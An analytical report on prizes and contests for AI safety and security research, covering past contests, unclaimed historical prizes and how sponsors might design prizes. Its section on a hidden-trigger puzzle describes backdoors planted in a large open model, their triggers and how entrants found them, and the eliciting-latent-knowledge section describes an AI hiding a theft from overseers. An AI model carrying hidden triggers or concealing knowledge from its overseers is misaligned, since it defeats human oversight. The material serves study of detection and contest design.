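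Boudreau and colleagues examined the number of rivals more directly, using contests on TopCoder, a website where programmers compete to solve problems. Entrants had 75 minutes to solve three problems, and software scored each solution on correctness and speed. TopCoder split the entrants into virtual rooms of up to 20 people, who competed mainly against each other. Room sizes varied partly because some people failed to turn up, so Boudreau and colleagues could compare rooms of different sizes working on the same problem. They had 9,661 observations of a room working on a problem, covering 645 problems.

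Each extra rival lowered the average score in a room by about 5 points, compared with an overall average of 283. Going from 15 competitors to 20 would lower the average by about 25 points, or 9%. But a sponsor usually cares about the best solution, and more competitors also raise the chance that somebody finds an unusually good one. Which effect was larger depended on how uncertain the route to a solution was.

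To measure this uncertainty, Boudreau and colleagues counted how many fields of knowledge, such as geometry or graph theory, each problem drew on. Problems from a single field usually had a standard approach. One of these asked how far a stack of playing cards could reach over the edge of a table, and 82% of the 264 submitted solutions were correct. A problem about basketball tactics combined three fields, and only 47 of the 338 people who opened it solved it. Adding competitors improved the best result on the more uncertain problems and made it worse on the more routine ones.

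A safety sponsor could use this finding when deciding whom to admit to a contest. A contest to make a known type of detector run faster might do better with a few selected teams, while a contest to find an entirely new way of detecting deception has more to gain from open entry. However, the sponsor would have to guess how uncertain the problem is before anyone has worked on it.

All of these contests were much easier to run than a contest for most AI safety research would be. The longest task with a known time limit took 54 hours, and judges or software could assess the results straight away. Graff Zivin and Lyons leave open whether their findings apply to longer and more complex projects. Their judges also considered novelty and could compare each entry with products already on the market. In safety research, a single large prize may well encourage bold entries, but the judges might not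 find out for years which of them are right.

### Scored problems and AI agents

A reliable score makes a problem suitable for a prize, but also for AI agents, which can change a method, check its score and try again without a person supervising each step. One example is weak-to-strong supervision, in which researchers train a strong model on a weaker model's answers, as a stand-in for people overseeing systems more capable than themselves. They can score a method by how much of the strong model's ability it brings out. In a 2026 debate about safety prizes, one participant suggested that AI agents might already be able to work on this problem by themselves.

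If so, a prize may cost more than doing the work directly. Suppose that one attempt by an agent costs $500 and has a 2% chance of solving the problem. A sponsor who runs attempts one after another and stops at the first success will need 50 on average, at a cost of $25,000. A prize that attracts 200 separate attempts has a 98% chance of at least one success, but the purse has to be about $102,000 for each entrant to expect to recover its $500. The sponsor would be paying about four times as much, mostly for attempts it didn't need.

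Prize money would also tend to go to whoever could afford the most attempts, which favours frontier developers over outside teams. The prize would reward these developers for running software they already own, and the sponsor could often pay to use the same agents at the ordinary customer price.

Supporters of prizes reply that AI agents are most useful when a gradually rising score shows whether the last change helped. Some goals have a clear end point but give no such guidance. For example, a sponsor might ask for a new model and a mathematical proof that it can never take certain actions. A computer can check the finished proof, but a failed attempt may reveal little about how close it came. A prize could attract people with an unusual idea about where to begin. This advantage could shrink as agents improve, since AI systems can already find proofs for some hard mathematical problems.

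A prize can also bring in information that the sponsor doesn't have. The $25,000 figure is right only if the sponsor knows which agent to use and how to instruct it, and if each attempt has a 2% chance of success. If all the sponsor's attempts rely on the same mistaken idea, running more of them won't help. Entrants with different agents and ideas might succeed where the sponsor's attempts would all have failed.

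A weak score is also more dangerous when many attempts are easy to make. Suppose the sponsor tests changes that have no real effect, and chance moves each score with a standard deviation of one point. The best of ten changes will appear to gain about 1.5 points on average, the best of 100 about 2.5, and the best of 1,000 about 3.2. Testing the winner again on new cases corrects for this luck, but not for a flaw in the test itself. For example, if every deceptive answer in both sets of cases is unusually long, a detector that only measures length will still score well.

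Sponsors might therefore get more from prizes for finding such flaws. An entrant could win by producing a detector that scores well and showing that it fails on ordinary examples of deception. Judges could check both claims, and each winning entry would help the sponsor write a better test. The sponsor could then leave AI agents to improve the score and use grants to pay people to study what the score doesn't measure. Holmstrom and Milgrom similarly recommend separating work that is easy to measure from work that isn't.

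## What have AI safety and security contests paid for so far?

Since 2022, funders have run several small contests in AI safety and a far larger one in AI security. Most of the small contests rewarded ideas, essays or sets of test questions, which people could produce in their spare time. The security contest required working software and paid its finalists millions of dollars.

| Contest | What entrants had to produce | Entries and awards | Prize money |
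|---|---|---|---|
| Eliciting latent knowledge, 2022 | A way to train a model to report honestly what it knows | 197 proposals, 56 awards | $274,000 paid |
| Inverse Scaling Prize, 2022 | A task that larger language models do worse than smaller ones | 99 submissions, 11 awards | $55,000 paid of $250,000 |
| AI Alignment Awards, 2022–23 | An idea about one of two alignment problems | 118 submissions, 12 awards | At least $57,000 paid |
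| AI Worldviews Contest, 2023 | An essay on when advanced AI will arrive or how dangerous it will be | 135 essays, 6 awards | $225,000 paid |
| SafeBench, 2024–25 | A benchmark for a safety problem | 8 awards | $250,000 offered |
| Hidden-trigger puzzle, 2026 | The triggers planted in three models | About 100 entrants, 3 of whom solved one model | $50,000 offered |
| AI Cyber Challenge, 2023–25 | A program that finds and fixes software flaws by itself | 42 teams, 7 finalists | $22.5 million paid to finalists |

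### Ideas and arguments

In early 2022, the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit, offered prizes for progress on a problem it calls eliciting latent knowledge. In ARC's example, an AI system guards a diamond and predicts what the vault's cameras will show. If a thief puts a picture of the diamond in front of a camera, the video looks normal, though the system may have worked out that the diamond is gone. ARC wanted a training method that would make the system report the theft. This is hard because people train a model by approving its answers, and they can't always tell an honest answer from one that matches what they already believe.

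Entrants could win a prize without solving the whole problem. In *Prizes for ELK proposals*, the Alignment Research Center (ARC) offered $5,000 for a proposal that could handle every counterexample ARC had described so far. A proposal could earn $50,000 if its idea was new to ARC and either looked promising or took a new idea to defeat. ARC kept full discretion over the awards and admitted that the rules weren't precise. It also offered to comment on rough outlines so people could find out early whether an idea was worth developing.

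Eight of the 25 entrants shared $70,000 in the first round of the Alignment Research Center's (ARC) ELK contest, according to ARC's *ELK First Round Contest Winners*. Over the whole contest, ARC gave 32 prizes of $5,000 to $20,000 and 24 honourable mentions of $1,000. Nobody won $50,000, and ARC found counterexamples to the main approaches among the winning proposals. ARC later published a paper on a mathematical question it considered central to the problem, but the paper was its own work, so it is weak evidence that the contest changed the direction of the research.

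ARC also hoped to find recruits, and said a major purpose of the contest was to help people understand the problem well enough to start contributing. The $274,000 would have paid one of the academics in the earlier example, at $150,000 a year, for less than two years. If the contest brought two or three capable people into the field permanently, it was cheap, but the number of prizes doesn't show whether it did.

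The AI Alignment Awards took a similar approach to goal misgeneralisation, in which an AI system keeps its abilities in a new situation but pursues the wrong goal, and to the problem of getting an advanced system to let people switch it off. The organisers wanted more people to think about these problems and did not design the contest for established researchers. They also thought neither problem was defined well enough for precise scoring.

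*Announcing AI Alignment Awards* advertised up to $100,000 for anyone who could make progress. According to *Winners of AI Alignment Awards Research Contest*, the seven main prizes were between $5,000 and $16,000, and five more people received $1,000 each, for a total of at most about $100,000. Open Philanthropy gave $75,000 to support the contest on the shutdown problem. The winning entries were ideas, and their influence is hard to trace because researchers who build on an idea may not remember where they first read it.

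Open Philanthropy's AI Worldviews Contest sought arguments that might change the foundation's views on when transformative AI would arrive and how likely it was to cause a catastrophe. Schukraft (2023), in *Announcing the Winners of the 2023 Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest*, lists six prizes of $25,000 to $50,000. One winning essay argued that financial markets were not expecting transformative AI within 30 years. The judges did not endorse every conclusion, and Schukraft could easily imagine another panel reasonably choosing different winners.

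The foundation separately gave $75,000 to the Forecasting Research Institute for an existential-risk tournament that had finished five months before the contest opened. Schukraft called the tournament's results the best recent challenge to the foundation's views on AI. So the contest had not prompted the work that its sponsor rated most highly. The foundation had already recommended $6.3 million in grants for the institute's future research, 28 times what it paid the six essay winners.

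### Tests and data sets

Larger language models usually do better than smaller ones. The Inverse Scaling Prize was a contest to find tasks on which they do worse, because such tasks may reveal flaws in how developers train models. *Inverse Scaling* (McKenzie, Lyzhov and colleagues, 2023) reports that each entry needed at least 300 examples, evidence from OpenAI's GPT-3 models, and an explanation of why the task mattered. The organisers then ran the entries on private models from Anthropic and DeepMind to screen out any that worked only because of some quirk of GPT-3. They also had people check a sample of the answers in each winning task.

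In one winning task, the model is told to complete "Absence makes the heart grow" with the word "heavy". Larger models are more likely than smaller ones to write "fonder" instead, as in the familiar saying.

The Inverse Scaling Prize organisers had planned up to ten prizes of $5,000, five of $20,000 and one of $100,000. They awarded eleven $5,000 prizes and none of the larger ones. *Inverse Scaling Prize Second Round Winners* explains that no entry revealed a problem robust, major and long-term enough to earn the grand prize. Open Philanthropy gave the contest a grant of $49,500, slightly less than the $55,000 the winners received.

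Other researchers soon used the winning tasks. *Inverse scaling can become U-shaped* (2022) tested them on Google's PaLM models, the largest of which took about five times as much computing to train as any model in the contest. On several tasks, performance fell as models grew and then recovered in the largest ones. McKenzie and colleagues report one task on which performance first improved and then got worse. It tested whether a model ignores instructions hidden in the text it is processing.

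The contest therefore showed that a trend in small models may reverse in larger ones, which is useful but not what the organisers were looking for. Some of the trends they rewarded did not last, which also supports their caution about the top prizes.

SafeBench, which the Center for AI Safety ran with money from Schmidt Sciences, paid for benchmarks directly. Three winners received $50,000 each, and the other five received an average of $20,000 if the remaining $100,000 of the purse went to them. One advantage of a benchmark over an essay is that others can use it straight away and a sponsor can count how many do. But academics already build benchmarks to publish papers about them, so some of the winning benchmarks might well have existed without the contest.

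### The hidden-trigger puzzle

The puzzle that Jane Street and Dwarkesh Patel launched in February 2026 comes closest to the trigger-detector prize discussed at the start. The organisers planted backdoors in three copies of DeepSeek-V3, an open-weight model with 671 billion parameters, about 48 times as many as the largest model Microsoft tested its scanner on. According to *Uncovering Hidden Triggers in Backdoor Models*, entrants received the full weights, an interface for questioning the models and reading their activations, and a much smaller model to practise on.

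Planting the backdoors took 20,000 GPU-hours, according to the same account. If the chips were H100s, that time was worth between $68,000 and $119,000 at the prices given earlier, more than the $50,000 in prize money. A sponsor who wants a test with known answers may have to budget more for building it than for the prize.

*My attempt at Jane Street's dormant puzzle challenge* cites the organisers' closing update, which said that about 15 people found the trigger in the practice model and three fully solved one of the main models. That model's trigger was a starting position for the Game of Life, a mathematical simulation on a grid, and the model responded by computing the next position. Nobody solved the other two models.

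Many entrants found odd behaviour that had nothing to do with the planted backdoors. In *Solving the Jane Street Dormant LLM Challenge*, Kruger (2026) announced in March that he had solved all three models after six weeks and more than 5,000 recorded tests. Another entrant congratulated him on a complete solution. The results Jane Street published on 12 May showed that all three of his answers were wrong. He had used one of the winning methods, comparing the altered model's weights with the original's, and had found many full stops and letter Os. He discarded them as noise, but they were the symbols that drew the Game of Life board.

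Judges without an answer key might have found Kruger's report convincing. Even the organisers did not fully control what they had planted. The practice model's trigger was the first 15 digits of pi, but general mentions of pi often set the model off too.

The puzzle provided evidence that about 100 entrants with full access to the weights could miss two out of three backdoors in a large model, but it did not produce a reliable scanner. It also drew in people from outside the field, such as Kruger, who has a full-time job unrelated to AI research. *Looking for backdoors in Jane Street LLMs* recounts that Patel advertised the puzzle on his podcast. Jane Street did not reveal the two unsolved triggers when it announced the winners. As long as the triggers stay secret, other researchers can use those models to test new scanners.

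### What the AI Cyber Challenge bought

DARPA ran the AI Cyber Challenge with another US government agency, the Advanced Research Projects Agency for Health. Teams had to build programs that find security flaws in software and write patches for them without human help. The organisers planted flaws in real open-source software, so they knew about most of the flaws the programs were supposed to find.

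A semifinal in August 2024 cut the field from 42 teams to seven. Each finalist received $2 million to improve its system, according to Trail of Bits (2025), the security company that came second. In the final a year later, the top three teams won $4 million, $3 million and $1.5 million. So teams received $14 million of the $22.5 million before the final, and kept it however they performed there. The $2 million awards were in effect milestone payments, and would have been especially useful to the three academic finalists.

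AI companies also contributed. DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025) reports that Anthropic, Google and OpenAI each donated $350,000 in model credits for the final, or $50,000 per team. *SoK* (Zhang, Park and colleagues, 2026), which draws on the contest's records and the finalists' code, puts each team's budget for the final at $50,000 in model credits and $85,000 in cloud computing. According to Trail of Bits' figures, no team used up either budget. The winner, Team Atlanta, spent the most, with $29,400 going to model queries and $73,900 to computing.

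Together, the seven systems found 54 of the 63 planted flaws and patched 43. DARPA first reported 70 planted flaws, and its later correction to 63 raised the share found from 77% to 86%. In the semifinal, teams had found 37% and patched 25%. The finalists also found 18 flaws that nobody had planted and supplied 11 patches for them.

DARPA puts the average cost of running the systems at about $152 per task, excluding the cost of developing them. According to Trail of Bits' figures, all seven teams together spent about $355,000 on computing and model queries in the final, while the prize money was more than 60 times as much. The low running cost matters to people who use the systems now, but a funder planning a similar contest should expect to pay far more.

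The scoring rewarded reliability. Team Atlanta won by 393 points to 219, largely because its two closest rivals' systems stopped working partway through the six-day final. Theori finished third, less than nine points behind second place, after losing 16 points for inaccurate submissions. Without any penalties, it would have come second and won another $1.5 million. Zhang and colleagues conclude that a system that reliably applied standard techniques would have finished in the top three. Many of them work at Georgia Tech, which was part of the winning team, but the scores and activity records support their point. Reliability and accuracy would also matter to anyone using such a system in practice.

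### From planted flaws to real software

All seven finalists agreed to open-source their systems. DARPA and its partner then added $1.4 million for teams that used the systems to fix important real-world software. Each team could earn up to $10,000 per project and $200,000 in total. The trade publication Cybersecurity Dive reports that by the end of this phase in March 2026, the teams had found 83 flaws in more than 30 projects, including Android and Linux. DARPA paid out $830,000, an average of $10,000 per flaw.

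The teams had to adapt their systems for this work. The contest had required data for a scoring program, but software maintainers needed reports that people could read easily. Trail of Bits built a new system to examine medical devices, because the devices' software is in a form that is hard for AI models to read. The company's work on these devices with the US health department has fixed many flaws.

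Companies that run critical infrastructure have been slow to adopt the tools. A Theori researcher told Cybersecurity Dive that the firm had signed agreements with fewer than five of them. Some companies did not understand how the tools would work on their equipment, others thought their own security staff were enough, and others were interested but couldn't get permission. The contest paid for finding and fixing flaws, and a larger prize would not have removed these obstacles. Infrastructure companies still benefit indirectly when teams fix open-source software that their suppliers use.

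### How much credit do the prizes deserve?

Of these contests, the AI Cyber Challenge has the strongest evidence of producing tools that people use, and the Inverse Scaling Prize most clearly influenced later research. The contest on latent knowledge may have brought in recruits. Lasting results from the AI Alignment Awards and the essay contest are harder to identify, although both could have influenced people without leaving a record.

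Even for the AI Cyber Challenge, some of the results might have come about without the prize. Zhang and colleagues tested existing methods on the contest's 63 planted flaws. Fuzzing, a standard technique that feeds a program many varied inputs to see which ones make it fail, found 34 of them on its own. The finalists found 54, including 22 (about 40%) that fuzzing missed. An ordinary AI coding assistant wrote correct patches for 33 of the 63 flaws, for a total of about $120 in model fees. Both tests were easier than the contest, because the researchers told the fuzzer where to look and gave the assistant an input that triggered each flaw, while the teams' systems had to do everything themselves.

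General-purpose models have since become good at this work too. Cybersecurity Dive reports that Anthropic's Claude Mythos alarmed businesses with its ability to find serious flaws. Members of the finalist teams, some of whom also sell security services, say their own tools are much cheaper to run. The contest probably made such tools available sooner and free for anyone to use. It is less likely that nobody would have built them without the contest.

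The small contests could not have paid for much work. An academic who earns $150,000 a year for 2,000 hours of work earns $75 an hour. The next table divides each contest's prize money by its number of entries and shows how much of that academic's time the result would pay for.

| Contest | Prize money per entry | Academic time covered |
|---|---|---|
| Inverse Scaling Prize | $556 | 7 hours |
| Hidden-trigger puzzle, if the full purse was paid | $500 | 7 hours |
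| AI Alignment Awards | $480–860 | 6–11 hours |
| Eliciting latent knowledge | $1,390 | 19 hours |
| AI Worldviews Contest | $1,670 | 22 hours |
| AI Cyber Challenge | $536,000 | About 7,100 hours |

Some entrants put in far more time than this. Kruger worked on the puzzle on evenings and weekends for six weeks and also rented computing time. People like him enter partly because they enjoy the problem. Even so, the difference in money helps explain why the AI Cyber Challenge produced complete systems while the small contests mostly produced proposals, essays and data sets.

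The number of research hours a larger safety prize would attract is hard to estimate. In 2022, the research organisation Rethink Priorities considered prizes of $100 million to $1 billion for alignment and estimated that a reasonably successful one might cost between $570 and $5,700 per hour of research. The estimate relied on a guess at how long mathematicians had spent on the Millennium Prize Problems, seven problems that each carry a $1 million reward. The author spent only about 16 hours on the study and considered its conclusions very preliminary.

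The study also found that funders lacked information about how well earlier safety prizes had worked, and suggested surveying experts. Organisers could collect some of this information by asking entrants how many hours they spent and what they would have done otherwise. They could then check a year or two later who was still working on the problem. For a contest with 100 or 200 entries, this would cost little compared with the prize money.

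## What happens when nobody wins a prize?

The organisers of the Inverse Scaling Prize did not give out the larger awards, but entrants lost little, since they could prepare a set of test questions in their spare time. An unclaimed prize matters more when teams have worked towards it for years. Some sponsors set a deadline that nobody could meet, and others wrote rules that entrants and judges interpreted differently. At least one prize lost its purpose because the technology advanced without it.

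### Deadlines that came too soon

In September 2007, XPRIZE, a non-profit foundation that runs large contests, offered $20 million of Google's money to the first private team to reach the moon. The team had to land a spacecraft, send a rover at least 500 metres and transmit video, according to Air & Space Magazine's *And the Google Lunar XPRIZE Goes to… No One*. A second prize of $5 million and several smaller ones brought the total to $30 million. According to SpaceNews (2018), the original terms reduced the grand prize to $15 million after 2012 and ended the offer at the end of 2014.

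XPRIZE extended the deadline at least three times, finally to 31 March 2018. It also dropped a rule that the finalists had to launch by the end of 2017. In January 2018, XPRIZE announced that none of the five finalists would launch in time, and Google let the purse expire.

Chanda Gonzales-Mowrer, who directed the contest, told MIT Technology Review that in 2007 the organisers had expected launches to be cheaper. More time did not solve this problem, because teams also had to pay their staff for longer. In the last weeks of 2017, SpaceIL, an Israeli finalist, was still trying to raise $30 million, more than the grand prize.

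A prize that nobody wins can succeed when it is offered again, if the technology has improved in the meantime. In 1919 Raymond Orteig, a New York hotel owner, offered $25,000 for the first non-stop flight between New York and Paris. The offer ran for five years without a valid attempt. Orteig renewed it for the same sum, and by 1926 better engines had made the flight feasible. Six airmen died attempting the crossing or preparing for it, two of them when René Fonck's overloaded aircraft crashed on take-off. Charles Lindbergh won the prize by flying to Paris in May 1927, less than two weeks after the French pilots Charles Nungesser and François Coli disappeared on their attempt. By a commonly quoted estimate, nine teams spent a total of $400,000, or 16 times the value of the prize.

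DARPA's first race for driverless vehicles also ended without a winner. In March 2004, it offered $1 million for the fastest vehicle over about 140 miles of desert, and the best one got a little over seven miles. DARPA doubled the prize and repeated the race in October 2005. Five vehicles finished the 132-mile course, and Stanford University's team won. AI Impacts' *Outcomes of inducement prizes* (2022) correctly lists both the Orteig Prize and the DARPA race as "awarded", but anyone judging them after the first attempt would have counted both as failures.

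Teams learned more from the 2004 race than from the lunar contest. All the vehicles in the race broke down or got stuck on the same course on the same day, so each team could learn from its rivals' mistakes and try again 19 months later. In the lunar contest, no team launched before the deadline, so nobody could learn from a failed landing.

### Targets that changed

The British Parliament's longitude reward of 1714 is the most famous inducement prize, and historians still disagree over whether anyone won it. Parliament offered up to £20,000 for a way to find a ship's longitude, its east–west position, to within half a degree on a voyage to the West Indies. The method also had to be practicable and useful at sea, which gave the judges, the Board of Longitude, wide discretion.

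From 1737, the Board gave the clockmaker John Harrison more than £4,000 in instalments while he developed a clock that kept accurate time at sea. On a voyage to Barbados in 1764, his fourth timekeeper was wrong by about 39 seconds, or about a sixth of a degree of longitude, which was well within the limit. However, the Board doubted that a single watch that had taken years to build was a practicable method. In 1765 it paid Harrison half of the reward after he explained how the watch worked, and held back the rest until other people could make copies.

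Harrison thought he had already met the terms. He also distrusted the Board because some of its members favoured a rival method based on the position of the moon. In 1773, when he was 80, he appealed to Parliament and received another £8,750. He received about £23,000 in total, more than the full reward, but the Board never declared him the winner. AI Impacts lists the prize as awarded to Harrison, whereas the economic historian Zorina Khan stresses that nobody officially won it.

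The Board had a reasonable concern, since a navy needs more than one watch, but it should have required working copies from the start. An AI safety sponsor could easily make the same mistake if a team's method for detecting deception works only when that team runs it. A rule that an independent group must reproduce the result is simple to write in advance, but looks like an excuse not to pay if the sponsor adds it after a team has succeeded.

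The British innovation charity Nesta revived the name in 2014 for an £8 million prize. It wanted a quick, cheap test to help doctors decide when to prescribe antibiotics, because unnecessary use helps bacteria become resistant. The organisers hoped for a winner in about five years but had to extend the contest, and in 2024 they paid the prize to the Swedish company Sysmex Astrego for a urinary infection test. They also relaxed an early rule that asked for a result within 30 minutes, and the winning test takes up to 45. Holding out for the original limit would have made little sense, because doctors had previously waited two or three days for a laboratory result. But relaxing a rule can be unfair to teams that designed for the strict one or stayed out because they couldn't meet it.

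The Archon Genomics XPRIZE had the opposite problem. In 2006, XPRIZE offered $10 million to the first team to read the complete DNA of 100 people within ten days, for no more than $10,000 each. It later lowered the cost limit to $1,000 each and extended the time limit to 30 days. In August 2013, a few weeks before the contest was to start, XPRIZE cancelled it. Only two teams had entered, and companies were already reading a person's DNA in a few days for under $5,000. No one had met the revised target, but commercial competition was lowering costs so quickly that paying $10 million would have bought little additional progress. Cancelling made sense for the sponsor, but it left the two teams that had prepared with nothing to win.

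### A contested refusal to pay

Entrants made the most serious accusations against XPRIZE over Feed the Next Billion, a $15 million contest for substitutes for chicken breast and fish fillet. It began in December 2020, and its main sponsor was ASPIRE, Abu Dhabi's technology agency. XPRIZE set aside $7 million for the winner, $2 million for second place, $1 million for third, $2 million for a bonus prize and $3 million for payments along the way.

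XPRIZE changed the rules partway through. According to AgFunderNews' *XPRIZE ‘Feed the next billion’ finalists learn there is no $10m grand*, the new rule gave the main sponsor 90 days to accept or decline any investment or licensing deal before a team could offer it to others. A start-up that needed money quickly could hardly accept this. Several of the best-known companies, including Eat Just and Wild Type, left in early 2023, and only six teams reached the final in July 2024.

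XPRIZE then awarded none of the three main prizes. XPRIZE's *UPDATE ON FTNB* (2024) confirms that it paid out $3 million during the semifinals and that no team won the grand prize, although the finalists "came close". Four of the six finalists replied in a joint statement that they had passed every pass/fail test, and that under the rules the three highest scorers should therefore have received the money.

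One of the judges, the food scientist Kantha Shelke, told AgFunderNews that no team had reached the minimum score. A contestant replied that the public guidelines did not include a minimum score. The published documents partly support both sides. XPRIZE had promised the $7 million to the best solution that met or exceeded the requirements, and had warned teams that awards were not guaranteed. But XPRIZE asked for products that "replicate" meat in the public summary and products that "closely mimic" certain characteristics in the detailed criteria, so a team could meet the detailed criteria and still fall short of the summary.

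One industry source speculated that the sponsor had wanted to avoid paying for products it no longer wanted to invest in. There is no public evidence for this, and XPRIZE maintains that the judges were independent. But the sponsor had acquired a commercial interest in the entrants during the contest, and the judges had sole discretion over whether anyone won, so suspicion was likely even if everyone acted honestly. A published minimum score would have prevented much of the argument.

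The contest also diverted some teams from their own businesses. One contestant said that matching the protein content of meat could spoil a product's taste or texture, so teams developed versions they couldn't sell. The prize would have paid for this work if they had won, but without it they got less from their spending than if they had worked for their customers.

### How earlier juries chose winners

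Khan, who has studied prizes in Britain, France and the United States, thinks modern supporters of prizes rely too much on a few famous successes. A French society for promoting industry, founded in 1801, had offered 184,000 francs in prizes by 1820 but had paid only 41.6% of that. Some problems attracted no entries and others had already been solved, so a list of winners leaves them out.

She also found that juries often rewarded things other than useful inventions. In the French society's first half-century, sugar beet and sugar production received 9.3% of the money and locomotives 1.2%. Some awards depended partly on the applicant's moral character. In London, the Royal Society of Arts refused to reward patented inventions, so people with valuable ideas tended to patent them and leave the prizes to people with minor ideas. When Samuel Clegg patented an important gas meter in 1815, the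 society gave its gold medal to somebody else for a small improvement to his design.

In a sample of Britain's great inventors, Khan found that fewer than 40% had received any award. An elite education doubled an inventor's chance of getting one, but a scientific or technical education made no significant difference. This is good evidence of social bias in awards and honours. It is weaker evidence about prizes with a measurable target, because the sample includes medals and other recognition that juries gave for past work. DARPA's vehicles, for example, could be ranked by time regardless of who had built them.

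An unpaid prize can also discourage people from competing for the next one. In 1775, the French Academy of Sciences offered a prize for making soda from salt. Nicolas Leblanc found a workable process but never received the money, and the revolutionary government took his factory. Khan accepts that an unpaid prize may still succeed once, by directing an inventor to the problem, but argues that later inventors will expect less from the sponsor.

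Kudymowa and colleagues take her criticisms seriously and recommend prizes only in particular circumstances. They found only one study that established a causal effect of inducement prizes on patenting, the one on the Royal Agricultural Society's competitions. So there is little evidence that prizes usually work or that they usually fail.

### What the lunar teams did next

The Google Lunar XPRIZE is the best example of an unclaimed prize that still had lasting effects. SpaceIL launched its lander in February 2019, almost eleven months after the deadline, and became the first private group to reach lunar orbit. The lander crashed on the moon, and XPRIZE gave the team a new $1 million award (XPRIZE, *A NEW ERA*). The Japanese company ispace, which ran the contest's Team Hakuto, has reached lunar orbit twice (Mitsubishi Heavy Industries, 2026), although both of its landers crashed. It plans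 a third mission for 2028. Its American subsidiary joined NASA's pool of lunar lander suppliers in November 2026 (Aerospace America, *ispace-U.S ready for CLPS contracts after being added to vendor pool*, 2026).

Astrobotic, another former competitor, also won work from NASA. Its first lander had an engine problem soon after launch and never attempted a landing. Foust (2026), in *Dodging bullets and firing blanks*, reports that the space company Voyager Technologies bought Astrobotic in the summer of 2026 and was preparing its second lander for launch around the end of the year.

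By late 2026, none of the former teams had landed a working spacecraft. Of the first four missions that NASA bought from private companies, only Firefly Aerospace's fully succeeded, and Firefly had not competed for the prize. The contest probably helped to create companies and experienced engineers, but NASA's contracts gave them a customer. *Farewell GLXP…* (2018), by the former German team PTScientists, argues that the contest was worthwhile without a winner because it brought people together to work on the problem. Neither the team nor people who lost money on the contest are neutral judges, and nobody has compared the results with what the same engineers would otherwise have done.

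### Who pays for an unclaimed prize

When nobody wins, the sponsor keeps the purse and the teams bear the cost of their work. In the earlier example with a purse of 40, eight teams spend 4 each, and there is a 17% chance that they all fail and lose a combined 32.

This isn't necessarily unfair, because the purse is large enough to compensate teams for the risk on average. But it compensates them only for risks they knew about when they entered. Suppose the six finalists in Feed the Next Billion had equal chances and were sure that XPRIZE would pay the full $10 million. Each could then expect to win $1.67 million on average. If they had known there was a 50% chance that the judges would pay nobody, each could have expected only $833,000, and some might have stayed away. One contestant told AgFunderNews that their team had decided how much to spend based on its chances under the original rules.

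In the lunar contest, XPRIZE paid out a little over $6 million, while the teams and their parent companies raised more than $300 million. Some of that money had little to do with the prize, including $90 million that ispace raised for its own missions in December 2017, when the contest had less than four months left. Without that sum, the teams still raised about 35 times what XPRIZE paid them. Kudymowa and colleagues guess that a large inducement prize typically attracts between two and ten times its cash value in private money, and count this as an advantage. It is an advantage for the sponsor, but if nobody wins, investors and the teams' own members have paid for nearly all of the research.

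Sponsors also lose when nobody wins, because money held for a prize can't pay for other work, unless the sponsor has only promised it and not set it aside. The Bréant prize, a French fund of 100,000 francs for a cure for cholera, remained mostly unspent well into the twentieth century. Khan points out that the money could have paid for more productive research. A deadline limits how long the money is tied up, but it also lets a sponsor wait for a team to come close and then keep the money.

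### If nobody wins a prize for solving alignment

Suppose a donor offers a very large prize for solving alignment, to be paid when a panel of researchers agrees that someone has done it. Ten years later, nobody has won it. Whether this shows that alignment is extremely hard depends on who tried and how the panel judged them.

Suppose that before the contest there was a 50% chance that the problem could be solved with the available methods, and that if it could, each serious team had a 20% chance of solving it. The table gives the chance that the problem was solvable with those methods, given that nobody claimed the prize.

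| What happened before the deadline | Chance that the problem was solvable |
|---|---|
| No serious team entered | 50% |
| One serious team entered | 44% |
| Eight teams entered, but all used the same method and would have succeeded or failed together | 44% |
| Eight teams used independent methods, and the panel would have rejected half of all working solutions | 30% |
| Eight teams used independent methods, and the panel would have recognised any solution | 14% |

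If no serious team enters, the donor learns nothing about alignment, though it may learn that the prize was too small or that teams didn't trust the panel. If eight teams work independently and all fail a reliable test, that is strong evidence that the problem is hard. The hidden-trigger puzzle came fairly close to this second case, since its organisers knew that answers existed. Nobody solved two of its models, which is therefore some evidence of the limits of the entrants' methods.

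An unclaimed prize for alignment as a whole would be much harder to interpret. The panel might have rejected a sound method because it couldn't rule out a hidden flaw, or its members might have disagreed about what counts as a solution. Before announcing the prize, the donor could test for this by describing several imaginary results, some much stronger than anything that exists, and asking each panel member separately which should win. If they can't agree, they are unlikely to agree on a real result, and the donor should choose a narrower goal.

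Interim payments solve part of the problem. The six academics in the earlier example spend $1.8 million and have a one-in-eight chance of success, so they need a prize of $14.4 million, or $28.8 million if they think the panel will pay a deserving winner only half the time. Suppose each team also has an even chance of earning $600,000 for an intermediate result that is easy to check. This is worth $300,000 to the team on average. Because the team has only a one-in-16 chance of being paid the final prize, the prize it needs falls by $4.8 million, to $24 million. With eight such teams, the sponsor's average cost stays the same, but the teams recover an average of $2.4 million of the $14.4 million they spend between them, even if the panel never awards the final prize. A team that misses the intermediate goal can also stop early and save the rest of its costs.

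The sponsor still has to choose the right intermediate goals. Years into the lunar contest, XPRIZE offered milestone prizes for progress on landing, mobility and imaging, partly to help fund the best ideas, according to Scientific American. In January 2015, it gave five teams a total of $5.25 million. SpaceNews noted that the teams' achievements varied widely, even within the same category. According to its list of awards, $2.5 million went to Astrobotic and Part-Time Scientists (later PTScientists), neither of which was among the five finalists two years later. SpaceIL, which later became the first team to reach lunar orbit, won none of these awards.

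The milestone money wasn't necessarily wasted, since Astrobotic went on to build landers. For alignment, the safest milestones are results that would be useful even if the full problem remained unsolved, such as a reliable detector for one kind of deception or a demonstration that a popular training method fails. If nobody can define the final goal, adding milestones won't make it easier to judge whether someone has reached it.

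The donor could also reassure teams that it will pay by promising, as the air-race organisers did, to give the whole purse to the best contributions if nobody meets the full goal by the deadline. In the eight-team example, a guaranteed purse of 32 would attract as many teams as an ordinary purse of 38.5, at the same average cost. But teams might then aim only to be slightly better than weak rivals.

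AI safety moves quickly, so a sponsor should also plan for the situation that ended the Archon prize. A frontier developer might publish a solution to part of the problem, or AI agents might make it cheap to solve, while outside teams are halfway through their work. The rules could let the sponsor cancel in that case but require it to repay the teams' documented costs up to a fixed limit. Without such a rule, the sponsor would have to choose between paying for something it no longer needs and leaving the teams to cover their own costs.

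## What changes when AI developers sponsor, judge or enter a contest?

AI developers have helped with several of the contests described above, for instance by donating model credits to the AI Cyber Challenge. A developer can also pay for a contest about its own model, judge the entries, or compete. Developers bring money, expertise or computing power that outsiders lack, but they have an interest in the result.

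### OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b challenge

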